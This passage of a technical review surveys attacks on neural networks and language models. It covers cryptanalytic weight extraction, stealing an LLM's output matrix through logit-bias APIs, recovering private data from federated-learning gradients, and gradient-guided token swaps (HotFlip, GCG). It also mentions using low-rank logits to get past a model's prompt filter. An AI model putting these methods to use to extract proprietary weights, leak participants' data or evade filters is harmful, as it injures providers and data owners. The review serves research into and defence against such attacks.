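Their objection concerns hidden units that are on for almost every input. Such a unit passes its input straight through, so it acts as an affine map and produces no kink for the attacker to find. It still affects the next layer, and leaving it out causes errors that stop the attack from going further. In accurate trained networks, they found units that took exponentially more queries to switch as depth increased. Units that are always off don't cause this problem, because they contribute nothing to the next layer.

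How often this happens is unclear. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on units in their networks only before training. Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy, *cross-layer extraction*, which infers such a unit's weights from kinks in the following layer. The copy is then correct whenever the unit is on, which is true for nearly all inputs.

The same researchers later carried out a complete attack on trained networks using labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, note that *Navigating the Deep* had already shown that such an attack is feasible when the network returns scores. With labels only, recovering the signs was again the obstacle. The 2024 method follows the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measures how soon a unit in a later layer switches. It needs 100 to 1,000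 bends per hidden unit, and the attacker must follow the boundary very accurately.

Their replacement makes no further queries. A hidden unit's weight vector contributes to the gradient that determines the decision boundary's direction only where the unit is on. In many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the weight vector and the direction perpendicular to the boundary should vary more on the side where the unit is on. The final version also corrects for trained weight vectors' tendency to cluster in certain directions.

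In a trained network with five hidden layers of 128 units, this method found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per unit, compared with 337 for the walking method. Both tests used error-free information about the bends and the earlier layers, which a real attacker would not have.

The complete attack targeted much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). It recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The copies chose the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. These figures don't directly measure how often the copies agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothes.

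The table compares the cost of extraction with scores and with labels. Parameter counts are approximate.

| Attack | Network returns | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Score | 128 | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Carlini and colleagues | Score | 40, 20 | 4,000 | 370,000 |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Label | Four of 16 | 13,500 | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Label | Six of 16 | 14,100 | 106 billion |

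Recovering the 128-unit network's weights from its scores took about 30 queries per parameter, while recovering those of the network with four hidden layers from its labels took about 390,000 per parameter. At a thousand queries a second, the attack would take two months on the four-layer network and more than three years on the six-layer one.

Almost all of these queries go into collecting bends. Each bend takes about 264,000 queries because the attacker has to search separately along each of the 784 inputs to find the direction of the decision boundary on both sides of the bend. The deeper network also needed 400,000 bends instead of 20,000. Extraction is therefore still possible when a network returns only labels, but it takes far more queries, even for tiny networks.

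### Recovering the architecture as well

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the network's layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is unnecessary for small networks that return scores. The attack guesses a layer's width, starting from one unit, and looks in the next steps of the extraction for evidence that the guess is right or wrong.

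If the attacker guesses too many units for a layer, nothing in the next layer depends on the extra ones. For example, guessing 12 units for a layer of 10 produces next-layer weight vectors that end in two zeros. The attacker can also test the guess with the sign check from the small network, in which the output stays the same on one side of a kink. If the guess is too low, the attacker can't hold the overlooked units fixed, so the output changes on both sides.

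The attack recovered the architecture of all six networks in Shen and colleagues' main results. On three of them, the researchers gave the zero-based version the correct signs instead of having it find them. The version based on the sign check recovered two of those three without this help, so only the result for the third, a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, depends on being given the signs. The largest network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs, or about 55,000 parameters. Using the sign check, the attack on this network needed 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes. Hiding the architecture is therefore weak protection for a network of this size.

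### Rounding and low precision

To measure a slope, the attacker subtracts two outputs that are almost equal, and rounding can erase the difference. Suppose the small network rounds its output to two decimals. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.001, 1) raises f from 4 to 4.002, which rounds to 4.00, so the measured slope is zero. Rounding to two decimals can change the measured slope by up to 0.01 divided by the length of the step.

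A longer step solves the problem in this example. At (1.5, 1), f is 5.00 and the attacker gets the correct slope of 2. But the step must not cross a kink, and large networks have many, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's counts showed. The more pieces a network has, the shorter the attacker's steps must be, and shorter steps require more precise outputs from the network.

An attacker can reduce this error when the network has several outputs. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) observe that when one hidden unit switches, the gradients of all the outputs jump along the same line. Suppose the small network had another output, h1 + 2·h2. When x1 passes 2, the gradient of the original output jumps by (−3, 0) and that of the new one by (2, 0). Stacking these jumps as rows gives a matrix of rank one, because both are multiples of the hidden unit's weight vector, (1, 0).

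With rounding errors, the rows are no longer exact multiples of each other. Singular value decomposition finds the rank-one matrix closest to the measurements, and so combines all the outputs into one estimate of the weight vector. This needs no extra queries, since each answer already contains every output. Abad and colleagues tested the method in 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and report that it recovered the weights better, particularly at 32 bits. They improve one step of the attack and don't claim to extract whole networks at low precision.

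Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that the polynomial-time extraction attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple ReLU networks. They consider these attacks inapplicable to the larger convolutional networks in their study, which compute in 16 bits. AI chips are built to multiply matrices at 16 bits or fewer, so the need for 64-bit arithmetic rules out most networks in practical use. Convolution itself may be less of an obstacle, since a convolutional layer is a special case of a matrix multiplication, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack applies to convolutional networks unchanged.

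Qaiss and colleagues instead try to recover the weights by measuring a chip's power consumption while it runs the network. Low precision makes this harder too. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.003 to 8 gives 8 again, and different weights can produce the same trace (a recording of the power consumption during one run). In simulations without measurement noise, they needed 5,000 traces to copy an eight-layer convolutional network well enough to match its accuracy. An 11-layer network took 20,000, and for ResNet-18, with 21 layers by their count, even 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

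### Why the attacker needs kinks

Carlini and colleagues call ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack, and they noted in 2020 that all the leading models used ReLU or a close relative. That is no longer true of language models, many of which now use SwiGLU. The slope of a smooth activation function changes gradually, so many units change slope at the same time and no sharp jump can be traced to a single unit. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, still has a sharp kink, and the attack of Canales-Martínez and colleagues extends to it.

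According to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, Fefferman proved in 1994 that perfect knowledge of the outputs of a sigmoid network, which is smooth, determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. But this theorem doesn't give an attacker a practical way to compute the weights from a limited number of imprecise answers. ReLU makes the computation manageable because the network is exactly linear between isolated kinks, and the attacker can measure the slopes of these linear pieces.

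Without a nonlinearity, an attacker could not recover the weights of the separate layers. Two linear layers compute W2W1x, and for any invertible matrix M, the layers MW1 and W2M⁻¹ compute the same function. With 128 hidden units, M contains 16,384 numbers that the attacker could choose freely. With a ReLU between the layers, the attacker can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number, adjusting the next layer to match, apart from special cases such as duplicate units.

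Suppose the small network accepts only inputs between 0 and 1, as an image classifier might. Then x1 + x2 is never negative and x1 − 2 is never positive, so every permitted input lies in one linear region and an attacker can't reach the kinks. Three queries are enough to find that f is 2x1 + 2x2 in that region, and this formula matches the network on every permitted input. But no number of queries would reveal that the network has a hidden unit that switches at x1 = 2.

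## Attacks that need only one exactly linear layer

Recovering a ReLU network's weights requires sharp kinks and very precise outputs, and today's language models have neither. But their matrix multiplications are still exactly linear, and two attacks rely on that instead. One recovers a language model's output matrix from its scores for the next word, and the other recovers private training data from gradients. Both also need a low-rank matrix, one with fewer independent rows or columns than its size allows.

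### Why a language model's scores fill only a small subspace

A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Its last step multiplies a hidden vector h by an output matrix W, which has one row per token:

logits = Wh

The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has dimensions. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so all its logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. The attention and SwiGLU blocks determine h, but the logits stay in this subspace however nonlinear those blocks are.

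Suppose a model has a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Two prompts return the logits (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), which fix the plane that contains every answer. An attacker who knows this plane can work out all four logits of any answer from the first two. For example, if the logits for a third prompt start with 2 and 3, they must be twice the first answer plus three times the second, which is (2, 3, 5, −1).

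If the hidden size were 4, W could be invertible and the model could then produce any four logits, so linearity alone would reveal nothing.

To find an unknown hidden size, the attacker stacks the answers into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition (SVD). The number of non-zero singular values is the number of independent directions. For the three answers above, the singular values are 6.48, 1.73 and 0, so the hidden size is 2. Real answers contain rounding errors, which turn the zeros into very small numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

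SVD also returns a matrix whose columns span the same subspace as those of W. This matrix equals WG for some invertible matrix G that the attacker doesn't know. In the example, W might have the columns (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), with (2, 3) as the third hidden vector. W could equally have their sum and difference as its columns, (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 2), with (2.5, −0.5) as the hidden vector. Both give (2, 3, 5, −1). The same ambiguity arises with two linear layers that have no ReLU between them.

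On six open models, the method recovered these sizes:

| Model | Hidden size | Recovered size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The attack's low count for GPT-2 Small is at least partly a property of the model. When Carlini and colleagues directly inspected the model's hidden vectors from 10,000 queries, they found only 757 independent directions at the default precision. The remaining directions appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, with much smaller singular values. The attack measures how many directions a model noticeably uses, which can be fewer than its design provides.

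The recovered matrices were also accurate. After choosing the best G, the typical error per weight was between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2 × 10⁻² for a randomly initialised model. Choosing G after the fact could make a wrong matrix look only slightly more accurate. In LLaMA 7B, each column of W has 32,000 entries, and G supplies only 4,096 adjustable numbers to fit them, so fitting an unrelated random matrix this way would remove only about 7% of the error.

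Low precision, which defeats most attacks on ReLU networks, hardly matters here. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to recovering its hidden size. Rounding the weights changes the entries of W but not its number of columns.

### Getting the logits through a commercial interface

Commercial providers don't show customers the full list of logits. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A log-probability is a logit minus the same constant for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

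An attacker can use the bias to make the interface show any token. Suppose the interface shows only the two most likely of the four words, and the logits are (2, 3, 5, −1). Adding 10 to the fourth word's logit raises it to 9, so the interface shows the fourth and third words, with the fourth's log-probability 4 higher. Subtracting the bias of 10 puts the fourth logit 6 below the third, as in the original logits.

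With five visible tokens, one serves as the reference and each query reveals four logits. The attacker can find the hidden size once both the number of prompts and the number of logits per prompt slightly exceed it. For a hidden size of 1,024, this takes a little over 260,000 queries if nothing goes wrong.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole matrix |
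|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | secret | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | secret | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers also extracted the whole matrix from ada and babbage, at a total cost of $16.

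Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size. They collected nearly 6,000 answers from a version of the model online in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. But their best guess was 4,096, because hidden sizes are often powers of two and corrupted answers can only increase the measured size.

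That guess is less certain than the measurement. It requires about 500 corrupted answers, and the power-of-two rule has clear exceptions, including OpenAI's babbage-002 at 1,536 and GPT-2 XL at 1,600. They also inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because other models of width 4,096 do, but this inference depends on the guess.

An attacker who has the output matrix W still lacks most of the model. In LLaMA 7B, W holds 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but they consider the result important because nobody had previously extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer.

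A full set of logits also identifies the model that produced it, because different models have different subspaces. Finlayson and colleagues could tell a checkpoint of a small open model from the ones saved just before and after it in training. A customer could use the same test to check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. This use does the provider little harm, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers might want to leave the leak unfixed because of it.

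### From a subspace to an ellipse

Nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before multiplying it by the output matrix W. The hidden vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which W maps to an ellipsoid. An attacker who fits that ellipsoid learns more about W.

In the four-word model, suppose that every hidden vector (a, b) has length 1. If the attacker's unknown G has doubled the first coordinate, the hidden vectors appear to lie on an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. The attacker knows that they should lie on a circle, so can undo the stretch. But a circle looks the same after any rotation, so the attacker still can't determine the rotation.

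*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes the whole attack by treating the possible logit vectors as the solutions of a set of linear equations, which SVD finds, and one quadratic equation, which describes the ellipsoid. Rotating every hidden vector and applying the opposite rotation to W changes no logits for any prompt, so no number of queries can determine the rotation. In a toy model with a hidden size of 64, the method recovered W up to a rotation with an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is roughly the limit of 64-bit arithmetic.

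For large models, fitting the ellipsoid takes far more work than finding the subspace. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so at d = 4,096 the attacker needs about 8.4 million answers to fit it, compared with little more than 4,096 to find the subspace. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimate the cost at OpenAI's prices of September 2025 as about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B at the price of gpt-4-turbo, it would be over $16 million.

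Computing the fit is harder still. The time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size d, so doubling d multiplies it by 64. They recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a hidden size of 64. Extrapolating from timings at sizes up to 256, they estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking this figure literally. Checking whether given logits lie on a known ellipsoid is easy by comparison. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold a provider's ellipsoid as a secret key and use it to settle disputes about whether the provider's model produced a certain output.

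An attacker can learn some details of the architecture much more easily. LayerNorm, a common type of normalisation, also subtracts the average entry of the hidden vector from each entry, which removes a dimension. The model usually then adds a constant vector, which hides the loss, but an attacker can reveal it by subtracting the average answer from every answer. Carlini and colleagues saw the expected drop in dimension in ada and babbage, which both use LayerNorm.

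### Why the attack stops at one layer

Below the output matrix, the network is nonlinear. Khilar studied a toy model in which an 8-dimensional input passes through a block with a nonlinear activation function and a residual connection, then through normalisation and the output matrix. The hidden vectors lie on an 8-dimensional surface, but SVD finds 40 dimensions because the surface is curved. Similarly, a circle is a one-dimensional curve but doesn't fit into a straight line. Examining small neighbourhoods of the surface gave 7 or 8 dimensions, and an attacker who compares this with the 40 from SVD can tell that there is a nonlinear block.

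The attack does not recover the block's weights. The input used only 8 of the 64 directions that the block's first matrix accepts, so what the matrix did to the other 56 had no effect on any output. The outputs therefore reveal nothing about 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 degrees of freedom, or 87.5%. Khilar concludes that the attack stops here because the outputs lack the information, so a cleverer method would not help.

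The general point is sound, but the 87.5% figure comes from the choice of an 8-dimensional input. If the inputs spanned all 64 dimensions, this freedom would disappear, though others would remain, such as adding two hidden units that cancel each other.

### What providers changed and what still leaks

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues informed the providers they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining two options that together revealed log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's.

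Removing the logit bias would be the simplest defence, but customers use it to steer a model's output. Letting them list forbidden tokens instead would preserve some of that control without helping an attacker. A provider can also refuse queries that use both the bias and log-probabilities, which by one estimate makes the attack ten times as expensive.

Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop an attacker who can still set the bias. With randomness turned off, the model returns the token with the highest logit. In the four-word example, the fourth word replaces the third as soon as its bias exceeds 6, and the attacker can find that threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The simplest version of this search takes about 10 queries per logit and the best version 3.7, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are visible. Finlayson and colleagues thought in 2024 that OpenAI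 was relying on the inefficiency of such searches. They noted that once one attacker finds and shares the subspace, everyone else needs only as many logits per answer as the hidden size.

Random noise in the logits protects the matrix better than it protects the hidden size. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the right size when the noise was as large as the logits. Too much noise also makes the model less useful. A provider can mislead the attacker about the size by adding columns to W and feeding them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 this way.

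Changing the architecture would remove the weakness, but the low rank that the attacker exploits also keeps the output layer to a practical size. To avoid the low rank, the model could expand the hidden vector to more entries than there are tokens, apply an activation function, and only then multiply by the last matrix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that matrix would have more than 10 billion entries.

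According to a later paper by Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities by October 2025. It offered them for a handful of models, and customers needed workarounds to get a model's full list.

A model's highest logits can reveal properties of an input that the query didn't ask about. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict such properties from these logits alone. Their accuracy was above chance with just the top 20 logits, a number that an ordinary interface might show, and with as few as 100 training examples. Longer lists of 66 to 82 logits contained about as much of this information as tracking the top two logits through every layer of the model. This leak doesn't depend on W having low rank, and restricting the bias doesn't prevent it.

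### Low rank over whole texts

The output matrix limits only the logits for the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern over longer texts. Each row of their matrix represents the beginning of a text, and each column pairs a continuation with a candidate for the next token. Each entry is that token's logit, shifted so that the logits for each text average zero.

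For a single continuation, the output matrix limits the table's rank to the hidden size d. For 100 continuations, the limit is 100d, because the output matrix doesn't constrain how the hidden vectors after one continuation relate to those after another. Yet low-rank matrices approximated the whole table well in a wide range of open models. This low-rank pattern is absent before training and emerges early in it, so the network learns it, unlike the low rank of the output layer.

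It is also only approximate. In the open model OLMo-7b, the singular values fall roughly as a power law with an exponent of about 0.54, with no sudden drop like the one that reveals a model's hidden size. The hundredth singular value is still about a twelfth of the first.

Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to get a model's answer to a prompt without sending the prompt. They wrote the prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. They then queried the model on only those prompts, combined the logits with the same weights and generated a continuation token by token. With OLMo-1b, the continuations were coherent, and the predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of earlier training checkpoints were. The weights are similar across models, so an attacker might compute them on an open model and use them to get past another model's prompt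 filter.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines the exact version, in which the rank stays at or below some d for every choice of beginnings and continuations. Such a model is equivalent to a machine that keeps a short list of numbers and updates it with an affine map chosen by the latest token. Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm with access to logits can learn such a machine efficiently. Learning it would copy the model's behaviour rather than one layer, but trained language models meet the rank condition only approximately.

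### Training data from shared gradients

In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. Each computes a gradient on its own data and sends only the gradient to a central server, which uses it to update the weights. The attacker runs the server, so they already know the weights. They follow the rules but try to recover the participants' data from the gradients they receive.

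For any linear layer z = Wx + b, the weight gradient is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The bias gradient is δ, so each row of the weight gradient is that unit's bias gradient times the input x. If one unit has a bias gradient of 0.5 and a weight gradient of (1, −0.5, 2), dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input, (2, −1, 4).

The rest of the network, however nonlinear, affects only the number 0.5, which cancels. The server needs just one unit with a nonzero bias gradient. If the layer is the first in the network, x is the private data itself.

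Participants usually compute a gradient over a batch of examples, which adds their gradients together. If a second input is (0, 3, 1) and also has a bias gradient of 0.5 at this unit, the sums are 1 for the bias and (1, 1, 2.5) for the weights. Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum then gives (1, 1, 2.5), which is the average of the two inputs rather than either one.

With b examples, the weight gradient still has low rank, at most b, because its rows all lie in the subspace that the b inputs span. SVD finds this subspace but not the inputs within it, since any invertible b × b matrix gives another valid factorisation. There are ways to resolve this ambiguity here, unlike in the attack on the output layer.

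*SPEAR* (2024) uses ReLU to separate the inputs in a batch. If a ReLU follows the layer, a unit that is off for an example contributes nothing to that example's gradient. In a batch of two, if a unit is on only for the first input, its row of the weight gradient is an exact multiple of that input. All such rows point along the same line, while the rows for units that are on for both inputs mix the two in varying proportions.

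For larger batches, SPEAR randomly picks b − 1 rows of a factor from the SVD, where each row corresponds to one unit. If all those units are off for the same example, the one direction perpendicular to the rows separates that example from the others. The attacker can recognise a correct direction because it produces a column of gradients in which about half the entries are exactly zero, whereas a wrong one produces few zeros. The bias gradient then gives the direction's scale.

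This attack exactly recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs, in about a minute per batch, from fully connected networks up to 2,000 units wide and 9 layers deep. Earlier attacks could reconstruct larger batches only approximately.

The search becomes impractical for much larger batches. If each unit is on for half the examples, a random choice of rows works about once in 26,000 attempts for a batch of 20, once in 670,000 for 25, and once in 11 trillion for 50. The method also needs exact zeros, which a smooth activation function such as SiLU doesn't produce. So one exactly linear layer is enough for a single example, but SPEAR also depends on the activation function when it attacks a batch.

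*DAGER* (2024) attacks transformers and needs no ReLU, because text comes from a finite vocabulary. It uses the gradient of the first attention layer's query matrix, which computes one of the two sets of vectors that attention compares. If the batch contains fewer tokens than the hidden size, the columns of this gradient span the same subspace as the embeddings of the input tokens (the vectors that represent them). The server knows every token's embedding and can test whether each one lies in that subspace.

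For example, suppose the batch contains two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient then reveals the plane in which the third entry is the sum of the first two. A token with embedding (1, 1, 0) lies outside this plane, so it fails the test and the text can't have contained it. A token that wasn't in the text could pass only if its embedding happened to lie in the plane, and an unrelated vector has practically no chance of that.

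This recovers the tokens but not the sentences. In GPT-style models, the second attention layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so DAGER builds sentences from left to right. It tries each surviving token as the next one, runs the text through the first block and keeps the extensions whose result lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. The first block can be arbitrarily nonlinear, since the server only runs it forwards. In models such as BERT, where every position depends on the whole text, the attack needs a broader search.

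DAGER recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, ten times the batch size of earlier attacks, and ran 20 times as fast at equal sizes. The total number of tokens limits the attack, because once the tokens outnumber the hidden dimensions, their embeddings can span the whole space and every token in the vocabulary passes the test. Wider models therefore expose more text. With 128 texts, a hidden size of 768 allows fewer than 6 tokens per text on average, while 4,096 allows almost 32.

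## Linear directions and word substitutions in language models

Attacks that follow the input gradient need local linearity as well as exactly linear layers, and local linearity is harder to exploit in text than in photographs. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a word with another word. The vocabulary has a limited number of token embeddings with gaps between them, so each substitution crosses a gap, and the linear approximation at the original embedding may be badly wrong at the new one.

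### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the tangent anyway. If a text contains token a and the attacker considers replacing it with token b, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ ∇ₑℓ · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇ₑℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and after that each possible swap costs only a dot product. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 13,800 single-character swaps, so testing them all would take 13,800 forward passes.

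The formula also has uses outside attacks on classifiers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning to choose the word swaps that would most harm another model trained on that text.

The small network with two hidden units shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose that a token's embedding is (1, 1) and that the loss is f, whose gradient there is (2, 2). The attacker wants to raise the loss and has three possible replacements:

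| Replacement embedding | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 1) | 6 | 0 |

The estimate ranks (4, 1) first, but that swap achieves nothing because the second hidden unit switches on as the input moves to (4, 1). An attacker who runs the network on the two best-ranked candidates discovers this and chooses (1, 3). Attackers can therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist, but they have to run the model to choose from it.

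Word substitutions change a model's input much more, relative to its size, than image attacks typically do. If two word embeddings have equal length and point in unrelated directions, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length. Even if their cosine similarity is 0.8, the distance is 0.63 times that length. By comparison, an image attack with a budget of 8/255 changes a mid-grey pixel by about 6% of its value.

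Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them into four subjects. They recomputed the gradient after each change, much as projected gradient descent does, and kept the ten most promising versions of the text at every stage. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles they attacked. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

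Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was much harder. On a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two embeddings had a cosine above 0.8 and the words were the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. One or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The low count probably reflects these restrictions more than any weakness in the estimate. Without them, the attacker could change "good" to "bad", which would also change the correct label.

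Experiments with adversarial training also suggest that swapping one character for another differs from slightly changing its embedding. HotFlip fooled the undefended news classifier on 98% of articles. Training with small changes to the embeddings, which correspond to no real text, reduced this to 87%, while training on real character swaps reduced it to 69%. The small changes may have protected the classifier less because they cover only the area close to each embedding.

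### How well the estimate matches the truth

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested HotFlip's estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, while looking for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature direction. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large collection. The researchers tested the ranking used by GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search method built on the estimate.

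For 50 directions, they took recorded searches and tried new swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across this ranking, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. But the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because the estimate did pick out some of the few swaps that helped a great deal.

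The even spread is weaker evidence against the estimate than it appears, because all 1,024 candidates came from the top 0.4%, by estimate, of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates did produce more improvements. A third test drew tokens from the model's next-token predictions. The useful swaps in that test clustered at both ends of the ranking, and those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting. The estimate seems to be systematically wrong for such tokens, not just noisy.

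GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST, a search that uses no gradients and proposes tokens the model considers likely, on only 56.4% of 486 directions. GCG did better in the early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. This would be expected if the tangent approximation gets less accurate as a change passes through more nonlinear blocks, though directions in late layers may be harder to activate for other reasons. ADAPT, which combines both kinds of search, beat GCG on 70.4% of the directions.

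Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, attribute the inaccuracy to the distance between the old and new embeddings. They search for glitch tokens, which a model cannot repeat correctly when asked to. Their method estimates the effect of a swap only for the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current one, runs the model on the eight with the best estimates, and moves to the one that performs best. Across ten language models, it found about 10% more glitch tokens in its first 1,000 guesses than the best earlier method. The earlier methods look for unusual embeddings and don't use this estimate, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from considering only nearby tokens.

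### When the input includes an image

Many language models now accept images as well as text, which again lets an attacker make small changes to the input. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, and another layer maps them into the token embedding space. The resulting vectors don't have to match the embedding of any word, and a slight change to a pixel changes them slightly.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attacked three open models this way: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They kept the question "What is shown in the image?" and altered only the photograph, with a max-norm budget between 0.002 and 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets are 6 to 16 times smaller than the 8/255 common in tests of image classifiers. The models' descriptions kept roughly their original meaning at the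 lower end of this range and became clearly worse towards the upper end. On that scale, the smallest budget is about half a brightness step in the usual 8-bit format, so saving the image in that format might undo much of the change.

The experiment shows that attacks made of small steps work on these models, but it doesn't show that the models are nearly linear across the budget. Each attack took 1,000 gradient steps, so the linear approximation had to be accurate only over the tiny distance of one step.

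Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' own attack also uses the exact linearity of single layers. Singular value decomposition shows which input directions a weight matrix almost erases, and the attack pushes the activations towards those directions so that the model loses information about the image. On Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced the word overlap between the original and new descriptions by a further 30% to 98% compared with the best of six other attacks. On Gemma 3, the further reduction was at most 3%. They point out that Qwen2.5-VL has the largest share of nearly erased directions and Gemma 3 a smaller one, but three models are too few to establish a link.

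### What "almost linear" might mean inside a network

Beren Millidge argued in a 2023 essay, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, that networks are almost completely linear inside. He called the idea speculative and supported it with a long list of circumstantial evidence. Linear probes can read many properties off a model's activations. Erasing a small subspace can remove a concept. In image generators, moving along one direction adds sunglasses to a face. Averaging the weights of related models can produce a working model, and so can adding together the weight changes from separate rounds of training.

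Probes and erased subspaces provide evidence about activations, while model averaging provides evidence about how a network's output depends on its weights. A network can respond almost linearly to small changes in its weights and still be strongly nonlinear in its inputs. For example, a·sin(1000x) is exactly linear in the weight a but oscillates rapidly as the input x changes.

One reader objected that circumstantial evidence is unnecessary because anyone can test directly whether a network f is almost linear. If it is, f(kx) should be close to k·f(x), and f(x + y) close to f(x) + f(y). The reader expected networks to fail this test and called the argument "a big non sequitur". Millidge replied that he meant that a nonlinear encoder turns the input into an internal representation, where features add up like vectors, and a nonlinear decoder turns this representation into the output. He said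 he had never meant that the map from input to output is linear, which is "clearly false".

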